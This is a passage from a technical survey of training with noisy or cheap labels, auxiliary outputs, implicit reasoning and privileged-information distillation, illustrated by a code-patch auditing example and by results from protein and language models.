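As long as $\eta$ is below one half, a higher $p$ still means a higher $\tilde p$, so a model trained on enough of these labels ranks the patches correctly. Anyone who knows $\eta$ can also recover $p$. Random errors average out in this sense, but only with more labels. With 20% of labels flipped, estimating $p$ as precisely as with error-free labels takes at least 2.8 times as many labels, and about 10 times as many if $p$ is 5%. With 40% flipped, it takes at least 25 times as many.

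Two reviewers who each catch 60% of flaws and raise no false alarms can still differ in which flaws they miss. One misses flaws through lapses of attention unrelated to the patch. The probability that he flags a patch is 0.6 times the probability that it is flawed, so the company can estimate the 0.6 from its audits and divide the model's prediction by it. The other catches every obvious flaw and no subtle ones, so training on more of his verdicts only pushes the model's answer for subtly flawed patches closer to "clean". Both reviewers are 98% accurate, so to tell them apart, the company has to check whether anything about the patches predicts which of the 75 audited flaws each reviewer missed.

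Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, analyse student models whose predictions depend linearly on their training labels. Such a student inherits the label errors it can represent and filters out the others. In one example, the cheap labellers have an average squared error of 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. Li and Cai also prove that unlabelled data and disagreements among labellers can't reveal an error that all the labellers share, though some gold labels can. Their proofs don't cover ordinary fine-tuning of a language model, which isn't linear in this sense.

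Experiments with language models show a similar difference. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, fine-tuned a model with 395 million parameters to choose among named options, such as the department that should handle a support ticket. They replaced 20% of the labels on their 2,818 training examples with wrong ones. The last column gives the number of clean examples that would have produced the same accuracy.

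| Wrong labels | Accuracy | Worth in clean examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 2,818 |
| 20%, picked at random | 83.5% | about 1,098 |
| 20%, always the most easily confused option | 79.4% | about 455 |

Each result with wrong labels comes from a single run, and a language model generated all the data, so the equivalents are rough. The researchers also used the test examples to find the most easily confused options, which may exaggerate the harm. Still, the gap is large, and real mistakes may be closer to the harmful kind. When a second language model's answers to multiple-choice questions differed from the original labels, they matched the easily confused option in 16 of 33 cases.

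Random errors can also reduce accuracy. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), three models learned to classify reviews as positive or negative. With 20% of labels flipped, they lost between 1 and 4 percentage points of accuracy. With 40% flipped, Qwen2-0.5B fell from 94% to 58%, little better than guessing, while Llama-2-7B fell from 94% to 85%. The paper also cites earlier work in which the language model BERT withstood artificial label errors but did much worse with realistic errors that depended on the input.

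Some methods try to identify which cheap labels are correct. *REALM* (2026) estimates the probability that each annotator's labels are correct, so that the model doesn't simply learn the worst annotators' errors. This should help when some reviewers are careless, but a single number per reviewer can't show that someone is reliable on obvious flaws and useless on subtle ones. *Trust Functions* (2026) instead tries to select the individual labels that are correct. When every reviewer misses a flaw, there is no correct label to select, so the company needs audits.

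### How many cheap labels a gold label is worth

The number of synthetic examples needed to match one human-written example varies widely between datasets. *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (Ashok and May, 2024) studied models trained on examples written by GPT-3.5, and estimated how many more of these would match the benefit of adding 200 examples written by people. The median was 237 for FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, or about one synthetic example per human example. It was 16,905 for WANLI, another fact-checking dataset, or about 85 to one, and 36,901 for questions about fairy tales, or about 185 to one. The high figures are extrapolations from a fitted curve. The paper interprets them as a sign that human data may allow performance that no amount of synthetic data can reach, which is what one would expect if the synthetic examples have systematic faults.

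Mallen and Belrose studied how best to divide a budget between cheap labels and gold labels. The cheap labels came from a small language model and cost a tenth as much as the gold ones. They trained a larger model, Llama-3 8B, on the cheap labels first and then on the gold labels, which keeps the cheap labels from outweighing the gold ones.

| Budget, in gold labels | Best accuracy | Best share of cheap labels |
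|---|---|---|
| 17 | 60% | 100% |
| 65 | 70% | 100% |
| 257 | 77% | 90% |
| 1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| 4,097 | 87% | 0% |

At a budget of 257, cheap labels account for only about half of the spending when they make up 90% of the labels. Larger models needed fewer gold labels, probably because they already had more knowledge of these standard language tasks and training only had to elicit it. Neither this study nor Ashok and May's separated random from systematic errors, so neither shows how the best mix of labels depends on the kind of error.

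Developers also combine the two kinds of label on a much larger scale. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a model that scores answers by how much people would prefer them. People fully verified fewer than 500,000 of its training comparisons, and an automatic process curated tens of millions more. According to the paper, most of the improvement came from the human effort, which covered a couple of percent of the data.

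The code company is probably closer to the middle of Mallen and Belrose's table than to the bottom, where cheap labels are no longer worth buying. Its 1,500 audits might put it near the bottom if half of the patches were flawed, as half of the examples in their tasks were positive, but flaws are rare among the patches. The company already has the verdicts, so it should train on those first and on the audits afterwards, or use a cascade, and spend part of the audit budget on the scanner's top tenth.

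## Training the property as an extra output or an internal feature

A company that has both reviewer verdicts and audits can also train on both at once if the network has a separate output for each. One output predicts whether the reviewer would flag the patch, and the other predicts whether an audit would find a flaw. A patch with a flaw that the reviewer missed is labeled "clean" for the first output and "flawed" for the second, and the two labels don't contradict each other.

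### Two outputs on shared layers

The lower layers of the network turn a patch into activations $h$, and each output is a small function of $h$, called a head. Training minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \ell\big(y_i, f(h_i)\big) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i \in \text{audited}} \ell\big(z_i, g(h_i)\big).$$

Here $y_i$ is the reviewer's verdict, $z_i$ is the audit's verdict, and $N$ and $M$ are the numbers of patches with each label. The first term is the main loss and the second is the auxiliary loss, with weight $\lambda$. Each head learns only from its own loss, but the shared layers learn from both. The head $g$ is like a probe, except that the auxiliary loss also changes $h$, which makes the property easier to read from $h$.

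The main task can be something other than predicting $z$, and for a language model it is usually predicting the next token. The builder can also make $z$ the main output and add an extra output for other information available only during training, such as the line of code where the auditor found the flaw. In both cases, the builder can discard any head that isn't needed once the model is in use.

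Rare labels are a practical problem because networks learn from small batches of examples. A random batch of 32 patches contains on average only 0.48 training audits, and an audited flaw turns up about once in 42 batches. The company could reserve half of every batch for audited patches, but the network would then see each audit about 67 times by the time it had seen each verdict once. A large network can memorise the audits with that much repetition, so the company has to monitor the loss on audits that it left out of training.

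### Features that help more as outputs than as inputs

A builder could train a model to predict training-only information as an extra output, or train one model to predict it and feed the predictions to another. Caruana and colleagues had this choice with the pneumonia patients' laboratory results, and extra outputs worked better. Caruana and de Sa later designed small experiments to find out why.

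In one experiment, a network had to learn $\sigma(A+B)$ for two random numbers between −5 and 5. It received each number as a ten-digit binary code, so it had to learn to decode the numbers before it could add them. The extra feature was $\sigma(A-B)$, which is almost uncorrelated with the target. With 50 training examples, the average error was 0.0648 without the feature, 0.0647 with the feature as an input and 0.0631 with the feature as an extra output. The last improvement is under 3%, but it was statistically significant over 50 runs. Predicting $A-B$ requires the same decoding as predicting $A+B$, so the auxiliary loss helped train the shared layer to decode the numbers.

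In a second experiment, the extra features were $A$ and $B$ themselves with random noise added. They helped more as inputs when the noise was low, because the network could skip the decoding, and more as outputs when the noise was higher. Very noisy inputs made the network worse than having no extra inputs, which never happened with noisy outputs. A noisy input passes its noise on to every prediction, and a network that relies on it learns less from the clean inputs. Noise in an extra output affects only training, where the network can average much of it out.

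*In-N-Out* compared the two uses on satellite data, with models tested in new regions. One task was to recognise cropland in the American Midwest, with location and vegetation measurements as extra information. The other was to classify land cover, with climate data as extra information and Africa as the new region. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Extra information | Cropland, familiar states | Cropland, new states | Land cover, familiar regions | Land cover, Africa |
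|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not used | 94.5 | 90.3 | 75.9 | 58.3 |
| As input | 95.3 | 84.2 | 76.6 | 54.8 |
| As output | 95.1 | 91.6 | 72.5 | 61.0 |
| Combined method | 95.5 | 91.9 | 77.4 | 61.5 |

Using the extra information as an input improved results in familiar places but worsened them in new ones, though the 84.2% is uncertain by about 4 points. Coordinates, for example, help a model fill in the map between surveyed fields, but mislead it in a state where it has seen no labelled fields.

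The researchers used the information as an output by first training the network to predict it from unlabelled data, including data from the new regions, and then fine-tuning the network on the labels. For linear models, they proved that this does at least as well on average as ignoring the information, however the inputs shift. The proof assumes that the extra information and the target depend on the input through the same few features. Under that assumption, the method should have helped in familiar regions too, but for land cover it scored 3.4 points lower there. Perhaps the features that predict climate are not quite the same as those that distinguish grassland from forest. The combined method recovered those points by adding labels from a teacher model that is given the extra information.

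### Protein models that learn about structure

The most thorough tests of these methods come from biology. A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, which come in 20 common types. The chain folds into a three-dimensional structure that largely determines what the protein does. Databases of sequences are far larger than databases of structures. Protein language models learn from hundreds of millions of sequences by filling in masked residues. Researchers want these models to infer facts about structure too, while still needing only the sequence as input after training.

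Chen, Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues (2025), in *Structure-Aligned Protein Language Model*, started from ESM2, an existing sequence model with 650 million parameters. They trained it further on 116,713 proteins with known structures, using three losses:

$$L = L_{\text{mask}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{feature}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{token}}.$$

The masking loss is the original training task, kept to preserve what the model has learned about sequences. The token loss is an ordinary auxiliary loss. The program Foldseek describes the local shape around each residue with one of 20 structure tokens, and a head learns to predict the token from the residue's activations.

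The feature loss compares the model's activations with those of GearNet, a network that receives the structure itself and stays fixed. Let $s_{ij}$ be the similarity between the language model's activations for residue $i$ and GearNet's activations for residue $j$, after two learned matrices have brought both to the same length. One half of the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(s_{ii})}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(s_{ij})},$$

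where $N$ counts all the residues in the batch. The language model has to pick out the structural description of residue $i$ from those of all the other residues. With 1,000 residues, pure guessing gives a loss of $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9. The other half runs in the opposite direction, from structure to sequence. A loss of this kind is called contrastive. It doesn't require the two sets of activations to be equal, only that matching pairs are more similar than non-matching ones.

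Measured structures contain errors, so Chen and colleagues also filtered the residues. They trained a small reference model on only the most precise structures and subtracted its loss on each residue from the current model's loss. They kept the 80% of residues with the largest difference. The difference tends to be small when the reference model also has a high loss, which suggests the measurement may be wrong, or when the current model already has a low loss and so has little left to learn from the residue.

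To evaluate the result, they froze the model and trained a small head on its activations for each of three tasks. The contact task is to find pairs of residues that are close in space, and the score is the share of the most confident predictions that are correct. The fold task is to assign the whole protein to one of 1,195 shapes. The last task is to assign each residue to one of three local forms, such as a helix.

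Chen and colleagues compared their model with two earlier ones that also start from ESM2 and, once trained, need only the sequence as input. In *Structure-Informed Protein Language Model*, Zhang et al. (2024) trained their model to recognise folds. In *Distilling Structural Representations into Protein Sequence Models*, Ouyang-Zhang et al. (2025) trained ISM to predict structure tokens.

| Extra training | Contacts | Fold | Local form |
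|---|---|---|---|
| None (ESM2) | 54.1 | 56.1 | 81.2 |
| Fold labels (Zhang et al.) | 57.4 | 67.3 | 79.9 |
| Structure tokens (Ouyang-Zhang et al.) | 55.6 | 47.9 | 83.2 |
| Features and tokens (Chen and colleagues) | 61.0 | 60.7 | 84.9 |

A model trained on one description of structure doesn't necessarily get better at the others. Training on fold labels raised the fold score by 11 points but lowered the score for local shape. Training on tokens, which describe local shape, raised the local score and lowered the fold score. By the same logic, a code model trained to name the kind of flaw may get no better at locating it.

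Chen and colleagues measured each loss's contribution with ablations, experiments that remove one part of a method at a time. With only the masking loss, further training on the same proteins lowered the contact score from 54.1 to 51.4. The gain from the structure losses should therefore be measured from 51.4 rather than from the original model's score. Together they added 9.6 points, bringing the score to 61.0. The token loss alone brought it to 53.7 and the feature loss alone to 59.1. Filtering the residues mattered much less, since the score without it was 60.3.

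The source of the features mattered a great deal. When Chen and colleagues replaced GearNet's activations with those of the structure predictor AlphaFold2, the contact score fell to 48.4, well below that of the model with no structural training. They ran only one cycle of AlphaFold2's main module to save computation, so the result may not apply to AlphaFold2 in general. But it shows that matching the activations of a model that is very good at a task can make the student model worse at that task.

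The structural training also made the model slightly worse at predicting masked residues. On nine tests of other properties, the model improved on six and got slightly worse on three, including enzyme classification. A smaller model, AMPLIFY, gained 11 points on contact prediction from the same training but lost 4 points at predicting whether two human proteins interact.

Other tests of sequence models with structural training have also given mixed results. Zhang et al. found consistent gains in predicting a protein's function, but the results for mutated proteins depended on how closely the property being predicted was related to structure. *Fitness Landscape for Antibodies 2*, a comparison of models, found that ISM models did better than ESM2 models on average, but not consistently at predicting heat stability.

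In 2026, researchers have looked for better targets and harder tests. *LC-SEPLM* (2026) trains a sequence model to predict whether pairs of residues that are far apart in the chain touch once the protein has folded. These pairs provide information that neither a single fold label nor a token for each residue gives directly. The paper calls its approach "practical but bounded".

*Atom-level Protein Representation Learning Improves Protein Structure Prediction* (2026) argues that the usual tests of protein function barely measure whether a model has learned about structure. Its own test gives a model's activations for a single chain to a second network, which predicts how two copies of the protein bind. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, ESM2 scored 0.374. S-PLM, a sequence model of similar size, scored 0.366, even though its training included a contrastive loss on structure. The paper's own model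 scored 0.477, but it needs structure tokens as input, so it isn't an alternative for users who have only the sequence.

S-PLM's result suggests that training on structure may add little that a demanding task can use. The sequence probably does contain the missing information, because AlphaFold predicted the structures in this test from sequence data. The test didn't include Chen and colleagues' model, which might have done better.

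### How to encode the target

A protein's structure is continuous, so turning it into tokens discards detail. *HD-Prot* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of a program that compresses a protein's structure and then rebuilds it. The average error was 0.37 ångströms when the program stored continuous numbers and 1.12 ångströms when it stored one of 4,096 tokens for each residue.

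Cross-entropy is also a poor fit for these tokens, because it penalises a model for choosing a "structural synonym", a different token that stands for nearly the same shape (*From Static Structures to Ensembles*, 2025). *Benchmarking Protein Structure Tokenizers as Generation Targets for Language Models* (2026) compared eight token systems by training the same 9-billion-parameter model to write structures in each, with the same data and computing budget. The scores ranged from 0.378 to 0.662, on a scale where 0.5 usually means that the overall fold is correct.

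The best explanation for the differences was whether similar codes stood for similar shapes. In one system, changing a single bit of a token's code lowered the score by only 0.019, while substituting a random token lowered it by 0.347. A model that makes small mistakes in such a system still produces a roughly correct structure.

More detailed tokens aren't always better. When Chen and colleagues replaced Foldseek's 20 tokens with a set of 512, the contact score rose from 61.0 to 61.9, but accuracy at predicting whether a protein binds metal fell from 72.3% to 70.5%. If the code company's auditors record the kind of flaw, the company must also decide how detailed the categories should be. A few broad categories would be a better target than 300 overlapping ones. With 300, cross-entropy would penalise predicting a closely related category as much as predicting an unrelated one, and most categories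 would have no examples among the 75 audited flaws.

### Writing the property before the answer

A language model can also write its prediction of the property as part of its text. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) does this with user simulators, which are models that play the part of a person talking to an AI assistant. The property is what the user thought of the assistant's last reply, which real users often don't say. Before each message, the simulator writes a short evaluation that includes a thought, a rating from 1 to 5, whether the assistant followed the instruction, whether the user's reaction is critical, and a few words of feedback.

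The evaluations in the dataset are inferences about what the real users thought, which nobody measured. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote all 238,636 of them after reading each conversation, including the user's next message. That message is available only during training, because the simulator has to write its evaluation first.

If $c$ is the conversation so far, $z$ the evaluation and $u$ the user's next message, the simulator learns

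$$P(z, u \mid c) = P(z \mid c)\,P(u \mid z, c).$$

With a separate head, the rest of the network need not use the predicted property. When the evaluation instead comes before the message in the text, the model can use it to write the message, but mistakes in the evaluation can carry over into the message.

Naous and colleagues compared simulators trained with and without the evaluations. In the table, recall is the percentage of real users' criticisms where the simulator also criticised the assistant. Perplexity measures how badly a simulator predicts the words of real users, so lower is better.

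| Size of model | Recall without | Recall with | Perplexity without | Perplexity with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 59.3 | 55.4 | 4.05 | 3.65 |
| 12 billion | 61.8 | 60.3 | 3.33 | 3.13 |
| 27 billion | 61.1 | 56.0 | 3.30 | 3.11 |

The evaluations made the simulators better at predicting what users write but lowered their recall, the share of real users' criticisms that the simulators also made. Precision, the share of the simulators' criticisms that matched a real one, stayed at 92% to 93%. In a second family of models, the largest drop in recall was from 65.1% to 55.9%.

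Naous and colleagues suggest that writing out thoughts makes the simulators more cautious, but their ablations on the 12-billion-parameter model don't fit this well. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 74.4 without any evaluation and 73.0 with the full one. If thoughts were the cause, removing only the thought from the evaluation should have raised the score, but it fell to 68.2. With only the rating, the score rose to 76.4, but perplexity was 3.63, worse than with no evaluation. Another possible cause of the caution is that about 85% of Gemini's evaluations record a neutral reaction, and a simulator that has just written "neutral" is unlikely to complain next.

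Gemini both wrote the labels and judged which messages were critical, so the most useful check is against real people. On 909 conversations that users had rated themselves, the simulators' ratings correlated with the users' at 0.38 to 0.40. Models of the same sizes that were only instructed to act as users reached 0.24 to 0.34, but the difference wasn't statistically significant for the largest size. The simulators had learned something about users' opinions, but a correlation of 0.4 is too weak to rely on for a single conversation.

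### Moving written steps into the activations

A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer. In implicit chain of thought, the training data contains these written steps, but the finished model answers without writing them, usually to save the time and cost of generating the text. The method can also make use of information available only during training. For example, an auditor's written reasoning could shape what the model computes internally before it gives its verdict.

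Yuntian Deng and colleagues introduced the idea in 2023 by training a student model to reproduce the internal states of a teacher that had its reasoning written out. In 2024 they used a simpler method, fine-tuning a model on written reasoning steps and then gradually removing them so that the model had to do more of the reasoning internally.

*Chain Of Thought Compression* (2026) describes a common later version, in which a single latent token replaces all the words of a step. A latent token is a list of numbers that the network receives in place of a word. The loss covers only the steps still written in words, so training doesn't specify what the latent token should contain and only rewards whatever helps with the later steps.

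*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes CODI, a form of self-distillation that also trains the activations directly. The teacher writes out its steps, while the student feeds its final-layer activations back in as its next input instead of choosing a word. Training combines a teacher loss, a student loss and a distillation loss, which compares the teacher's and student's activations at the colon just before the answer. The teacher has finished its written reasoning by then, so its activations should contain the result.

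*LoRi* (Solgi, Tian and Zhang, 2026) reports that implicit reasoning often gives less accurate answers than written reasoning. Its method matches broad statistics of the teacher's and student's internal states during reasoning, and comes close to the accuracy of written reasoning on mathematics problems. A model may also answer correctly without learning the steps. *Retrieval Grounding Latent Reasoning for Dense Retrieval* (2026) warns that in models that search documents, the latent steps may become shallow word matching if training rewards only the final result. It adds a loss that requires the activations after each latent stage to contain enough information to reconstruct the written steps so far. *TAC-CoT* (2026) uses a similar loss for models that call tools such as a search engine. It hides the reasoning but keeps the tool calls and their results in writing.

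Once a reasoning step moves into the activations, people can no longer read it. If a model writes that a patch passes a user's text to a database without checking it, an engineer can look at the patch and verify this, but if the model only outputs "flawed", the engineer has no specific claim to verify. The decoder that reconstructs the steps during training could generate an explanation, but it might give the reasoning that usually goes with such a patch rather than what the model computed in this case. When users can't measure the property themselves, the written steps may be the only part of the answer they can check, in which case saving a few hundred tokens is a poor reason to remove them.

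### Choosing the weight and the layer

The weight $\lambda$ matters most when the two losses conflict. Let $g_m$ and $g_a$ be the gradients of the main and auxiliary losses with respect to the shared weights. A gradient points in the direction in which a loss rises fastest, so training takes a small step of size $\eta$ the opposite way. To a first approximation, this changes the main loss by

$$-\eta\,\big(\|g_m\|^2 + \lambda\, g_m \cdot g_a\big).$$

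If the dot product $g_m \cdot g_a$ is positive, the auxiliary loss speeds up learning on the main task. If it is negative, the gradients conflict, and the main loss rises once $\lambda$ exceeds $\|g_m\|^2 / |g_m \cdot g_a|$. For example, suppose the main gradient has length 1, the auxiliary gradient has length 4, and the angle between them is 120 degrees. The dot product is then −2, so the main loss rises once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.5. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the main loss still falls at 80% of its rate without the auxiliary loss.

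The example also shows why equal weights don't mean equal influence. At the same $\lambda$, a loss with a larger gradient contributes more to the update. Chen and colleagues gave both structure losses a weight of 0.5 to make them equally important. Their ablations only switch the losses off, so they don't show whether other weights would have worked better.

The practical solution is to try several weights, for example 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and compare the models on examples outside the training data. The run with $\lambda = 0$ must use the same training data as the others. Without such a control, Chen and colleagues would have underestimated the effect of their structure losses. The builder should choose the weight by the loss on the output that matters in use, not by the weighted sum. Caruana and de Sa likewise looked only at the main output when deciding when to stop training.

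Even when the auxiliary loss falls, the main loss on new examples can end up higher than it would be at $\lambda = 0$. The tasks are then probably competing, and the builder can lower $\lambda$ or give each task some layers of its own. A quantity that seems to explain good performance can also be the wrong one to train. In the comparison of structure tokens, two planned changes to the training had no effect because the quantity they targeted had stopped improving long before the structures did.

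The layer matters because a loss attached to layer 12 of a 24-layer network trains only the first 12 layers and the head. If the head is too low, the network may not have done enough computation to infer the property. If it is at the top, the property may become readable only after the layers that could have used it. The company can reasonably start by fitting a probe to each layer of the existing model, using cross-validation on the 1,500 audits. It can then attach the head to the first layer where the probe does nearly as well as at the best layer.

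Even with a good weight and layer, the model may not use the property in its main task. Suppose the audit head gives a patch an 80% chance of a flaw, but the model writes that the code is safe when asked about the same patch. The head and the written answer depend on different aspects of the same activations, and the weighted sum doesn't require them to agree. The company can count how often they disagree on audited patches outside the training data. It can also shift the activations in the direction that raises the head's prediction and see whether the written answer changes, although a large shift may produce activations unlike any that occur naturally.

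If the company only needs a probability for each patch, such a disagreement does no harm, because the company can use the head's output and ignore the written answer. If it wants the model to explain the flaw or refuse to merge the patch, it also has to train the model's text to depend on the property.

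## Learning from a teacher that sees the hidden information

A separate head can predict a flaw without changing what the model writes about the patch. To change the writing, the company can let one copy of the model, the teacher, read the audit report and train a second copy, which sees only the patch, to write what the teacher would. Researchers developed this method in stages, starting with a teacher that supplied only probabilities.

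### Generalised distillation

Lopez-Paz and colleagues train a student in three steps:

1. Train a teacher to predict the label from the hidden information $x^*$.
2. Compute the teacher's probability for each training example, softened by a temperature $T$.
3. Train the student to predict from the input alone, with the loss given earlier, in which $\lambda$ sets how much the teacher's probabilities count against the true labels.

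For a yes-or-no property, the teacher computes log-odds $f_t(x^*)$ and the student's target is $s = \sigma(f_t(x^*)/T)$, where $T$ is the temperature. A temperature of 1 leaves the probability unchanged, and higher temperatures pull it towards 50%. With many classes, this softening helps the student learn which wrong answers the teacher rates as more likely. A yes-or-no property has only one wrong answer, so softening adds no such information and distorts the probabilities. For example, if the teacher gives flawed patches 99% and clean ones 1%, $T = 2$ changes these to 91% and 9%. If 5% of patches are flawed, the average target then rises from about 6% to 13%. A company that wants accurate probabilities should therefore keep $T = 1$.

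Lopez-Paz and colleagues tested four kinds of hidden information in simulations with 50 input features and 200 training examples. The models were logistic regressions, which add up weighted features. The student learned only from the teacher's predictions ($\lambda = 1$, $T = 1$). The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| What the teacher sees | Teacher | Student without teacher | Student with teacher |
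|---|---|---|---|
| Each example's exact distance from the true boundary, when labels are noisy | 96 | 88 | 95 |
| The input without the noise that the student sees | 90 | 68 | 70 |
| The three features that matter, the same for every example | 98 | 89 | 97 |
| Three features that matter, different for every example | 96 | 55 | 56 |

Giving the teacher the distances or the fixed set of features helped because the student's input contained everything the student needed, but 200 examples were too few to find the rule without the teacher. Giving the teacher the noise-free input made no significant difference, since the student can't learn from the teacher's probabilities how to remove random noise from a new example. When the relevant features changed from example to example, no weighted sum of the inputs could express the rule, so the student couldn't learn it from any teacher.

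A clearer version of the input can still help. In another experiment, the student classified handwritten digits shrunk to 7×7 pixels while the teacher saw the 28×28 originals. With 300 or 500 training examples, the teacher improved the student significantly, though the benefit shrank as the number of examples grew. Sharoni and Sabato's worst-case theory gives little reason to expect this gain, because their bad case for privileged information also paired low-resolution images with high-resolution ones. Perhaps shrinking an image, unlike adding random noise, leaves enough of the digit's shape for the student to use.

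The most useful result for the code company comes from an experiment with photographs. The teacher learned from 300 labelled images, then labelled a training set of 50,000. A student that saw noisy copies of the images improved when it learned from all 50,000 of the teacher's labels, but not when it learned from the teacher's labels on the original 300. The company can do something similar, because the files around a patch exist whether or not anyone audited it. It can train a teacher on the 1,500 audits with these files as extra input, have the teacher label the 98,000 unaudited patches, and train the student on the teacher's probabilities. The student would also learn the teacher's mistakes, and the teacher would have seen only about 75 flaws.

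### Context distillation

One can inform a language model without training it, by adding text to its prompt. This makes any language model a possible teacher. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) used the idea to get rid of a long prompt that made a model act as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The prompt took up room in every conversation and wasted computation. Fine-tuning on the prompt itself would have made the model produce more text like the prompt, whereas the aim was a model that behaves as if it had just read it. Context distillation therefore compares two predictions of the same ordinary text $X$, the original model's with the prompt $C$ and the new model's without it:

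$$L(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big).$$

Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) generalized this in *Learning by Distilling Context*. The developer supplies a set of task inputs, a template for the teacher's prompt, a template for the student's prompt, and a rule for extracting the part of the teacher's output for the student to learn. In one use, the teacher reasons on a scratchpad and the student learns to give only the final answer. For the code patches, the teacher's prompt could contain the patch and the audit report, while the student's prompt contains only the patch. The rule could extract both the analysis and the verdict.

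*Deliberative Alignment* (Guan et al., OpenAI, 2024) applies context distillation to safety rules. The hidden text is a safety specification for how the model should respond to various kinds of dangerous request. A model with the relevant rules in its prompt reasons about them in writing and then answers. A second model, which also has the rules, filters out poor answers. Fine-tuning on the remaining reasoning and answers, with the rules removed from the prompt, trains the model to recall the rules and reason about them. Reinforcement learning follows, with rewards from a model that can read the rules.

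A student can memorise a safety specification because the rules are the same for every request. But an audit report is different for every patch, so the student can reproduce only what it can infer from the patch. The part it cannot infer is the imitation gap, which training cannot remove, according to the proposition of Hossain and colleagues.

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) used hidden text of this second, example-specific kind in a task close to auditing. A cheaper model had to learn to grade a model's answers as an expensive expert grader would. The researchers showed the cheaper grader an answer and the expert's feedback, had it write its own assessment, and discarded assessments that mentioned the feedback. They then fine-tuned the cheaper grader on the rest. This recovered about 80% of the performance gap, as much as training on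 an equal amount of the expert's own assessments. Showing the cheaper grader only the expert's comments worked as well as also showing it the expert's deliberation and score. Training became unstable, however, and the researchers had to stop it early.

The filter catches only explicit references to the feedback. A teacher can repeat an audit report's claim about another file without mentioning the report. The company would therefore have to check the teacher's analyses against the patch and discard any that depend on information outside it.

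These students also train off-policy, meaning on text they didn't write, so they can drift when they continue their own. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trains the student on its own output, which is called on-policy training. The student writes an answer without the extra context, and training reduces the reverse KL divergence between its predictions and those of a teacher that has the context.

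### Training the teacher and the student together

Companies that sell the most capable models often hide the models' reasoning and show only their actions, such as a tool call that looks up a customer's order. Someone training a smaller model on these records can't see why the successful model acted as it did. Penaloza and colleagues give the recorded actions to a teacher, which writes its own reasoning. Their records came from DeepSeek-chat-v3.1, a 671-billion-parameter model. For each task, they took the shortest successful attempt and used it in one of three forms: the full tool calls, the tool names alone, or a hint in which the model being trained summarises the attempt.

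Privileged Information Distillation (π-Distill) trains the teacher and the student at the same time with the same weights, and the two differ only in their prompts. This addresses two problems with having the teacher solve the tasks first and then fine-tuning the student on its successes. A small model often can't make good use of the hidden information at first, and a teacher that can use it may write text unlike anything the student would write.

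Let $s$ be the task and everything that has happened so far, $I$ the hidden information, $o$ the reasoning and actions that the model writes, and $R(o)$ the reward. The teacher $\pi_T(o \mid s, I)$ has the objective

$$J_T = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_T}[R(o)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_T \,\|\, \mathrm{sg}(\pi_S)\big),$$

and the student $\pi_S(o \mid s)$ has the objective

$$J_S = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_T}\left[\frac{\pi_S(o \mid s)}{\mathrm{sg}(\pi_T(o \mid s, I))}\, R(o)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{sg}(\pi_T) \,\|\, \pi_S\big).$$

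The symbol $\mathrm{sg}$, for stop-gradient, marks a quantity that training treats as a constant. Both objectives use the same divergence as a penalty. In $J_T$ it moves the teacher towards text the student might write, and in $J_S$ it moves the student towards the teacher. A teacher that copied the recorded actions without reasoning might earn the reward, but would incur a large penalty if those actions were improbable under the student.

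The ratio in $J_S$ corrects for the teacher, not the student, having written the text. If the teacher had a 60% chance of writing a text and the student had a 20% chance, the text's reward is multiplied by one third. Averaged over the teacher's texts, the weighted reward equals the average reward the student would earn by writing alone, for the same reason that inverse-probability weights correct a targeted sample of audits. This requires the teacher to have some chance of writing any text the student might write.

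The teacher's texts are useful because they contain more successes. Training compares each attempt with the average of a small group of attempts at the same task, so a group in which every attempt fails provides no training signal. If the student succeeds 1% of the time, 95% of groups of five contain no success. If the teacher succeeds half the time, 94% of its groups contain both a success and a failure.

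The full objective combines the two:

$$J = \alpha J_T + (1-\alpha) J_S.$$

Training updates only the student's predictions at $\alpha = 0$ and only the teacher's at $\alpha = 1$. The student can improve even at $\alpha = 1$, because changing the teacher also changes the weights that the student uses.

Penaloza and colleagues first tried training a teacher and then a student. Fine-tuning the student on the finished teacher's successes did worse than fine-tuning on DeepSeek's actions and reasoning. Reinforcement learning on the teacher's attempts, which also penalised the failures, did better than that. Surprisingly, the student did best when they trained only a teacher that shared its weights.

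### Letting the student write

In on-policy self-distillation, the student writes and the teacher scores. Penaloza and colleagues' version has the objective

$$J_{\mathrm{OPSD}} = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_S}[R(o)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_S \,\|\, \mathrm{sg}(\pi_T)\big).$$

Zhao and colleagues proposed a version without a reward at about the same time. As Robert and Qader describe it, the student writes up to 1,024 tokens on a mathematics problem. A frozen copy of the original model, with the solution in its prompt, then computes the probability of every possible next token at each position in the student's text, without generating any text itself. Training lowers the forward KL divergence between the two models' predictions at each position, with a cap on the contribution of any one token.

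At each position, this changes the student's score for each token in proportion to the teacher's probability minus the student's. If the teacher gives "unchecked" a probability of 0.9 as the next word in an analysis and the student gives it 0.5, the student's score for that word rises in proportion to 0.4. The student gets a correction like this at every token instead of a single reward at the end.

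In the same week, Hübotter and colleagues proposed SDPO, a variant whose teacher sees feedback on the student's attempt, such as the error message from running the student's program. A company could similarly show the teacher an audit of the student's analysis.

| Method | Who writes the text | What scores it | What training updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context distillation (Snell and colleagues) | Teacher | Nothing; the student imitates it | Student |
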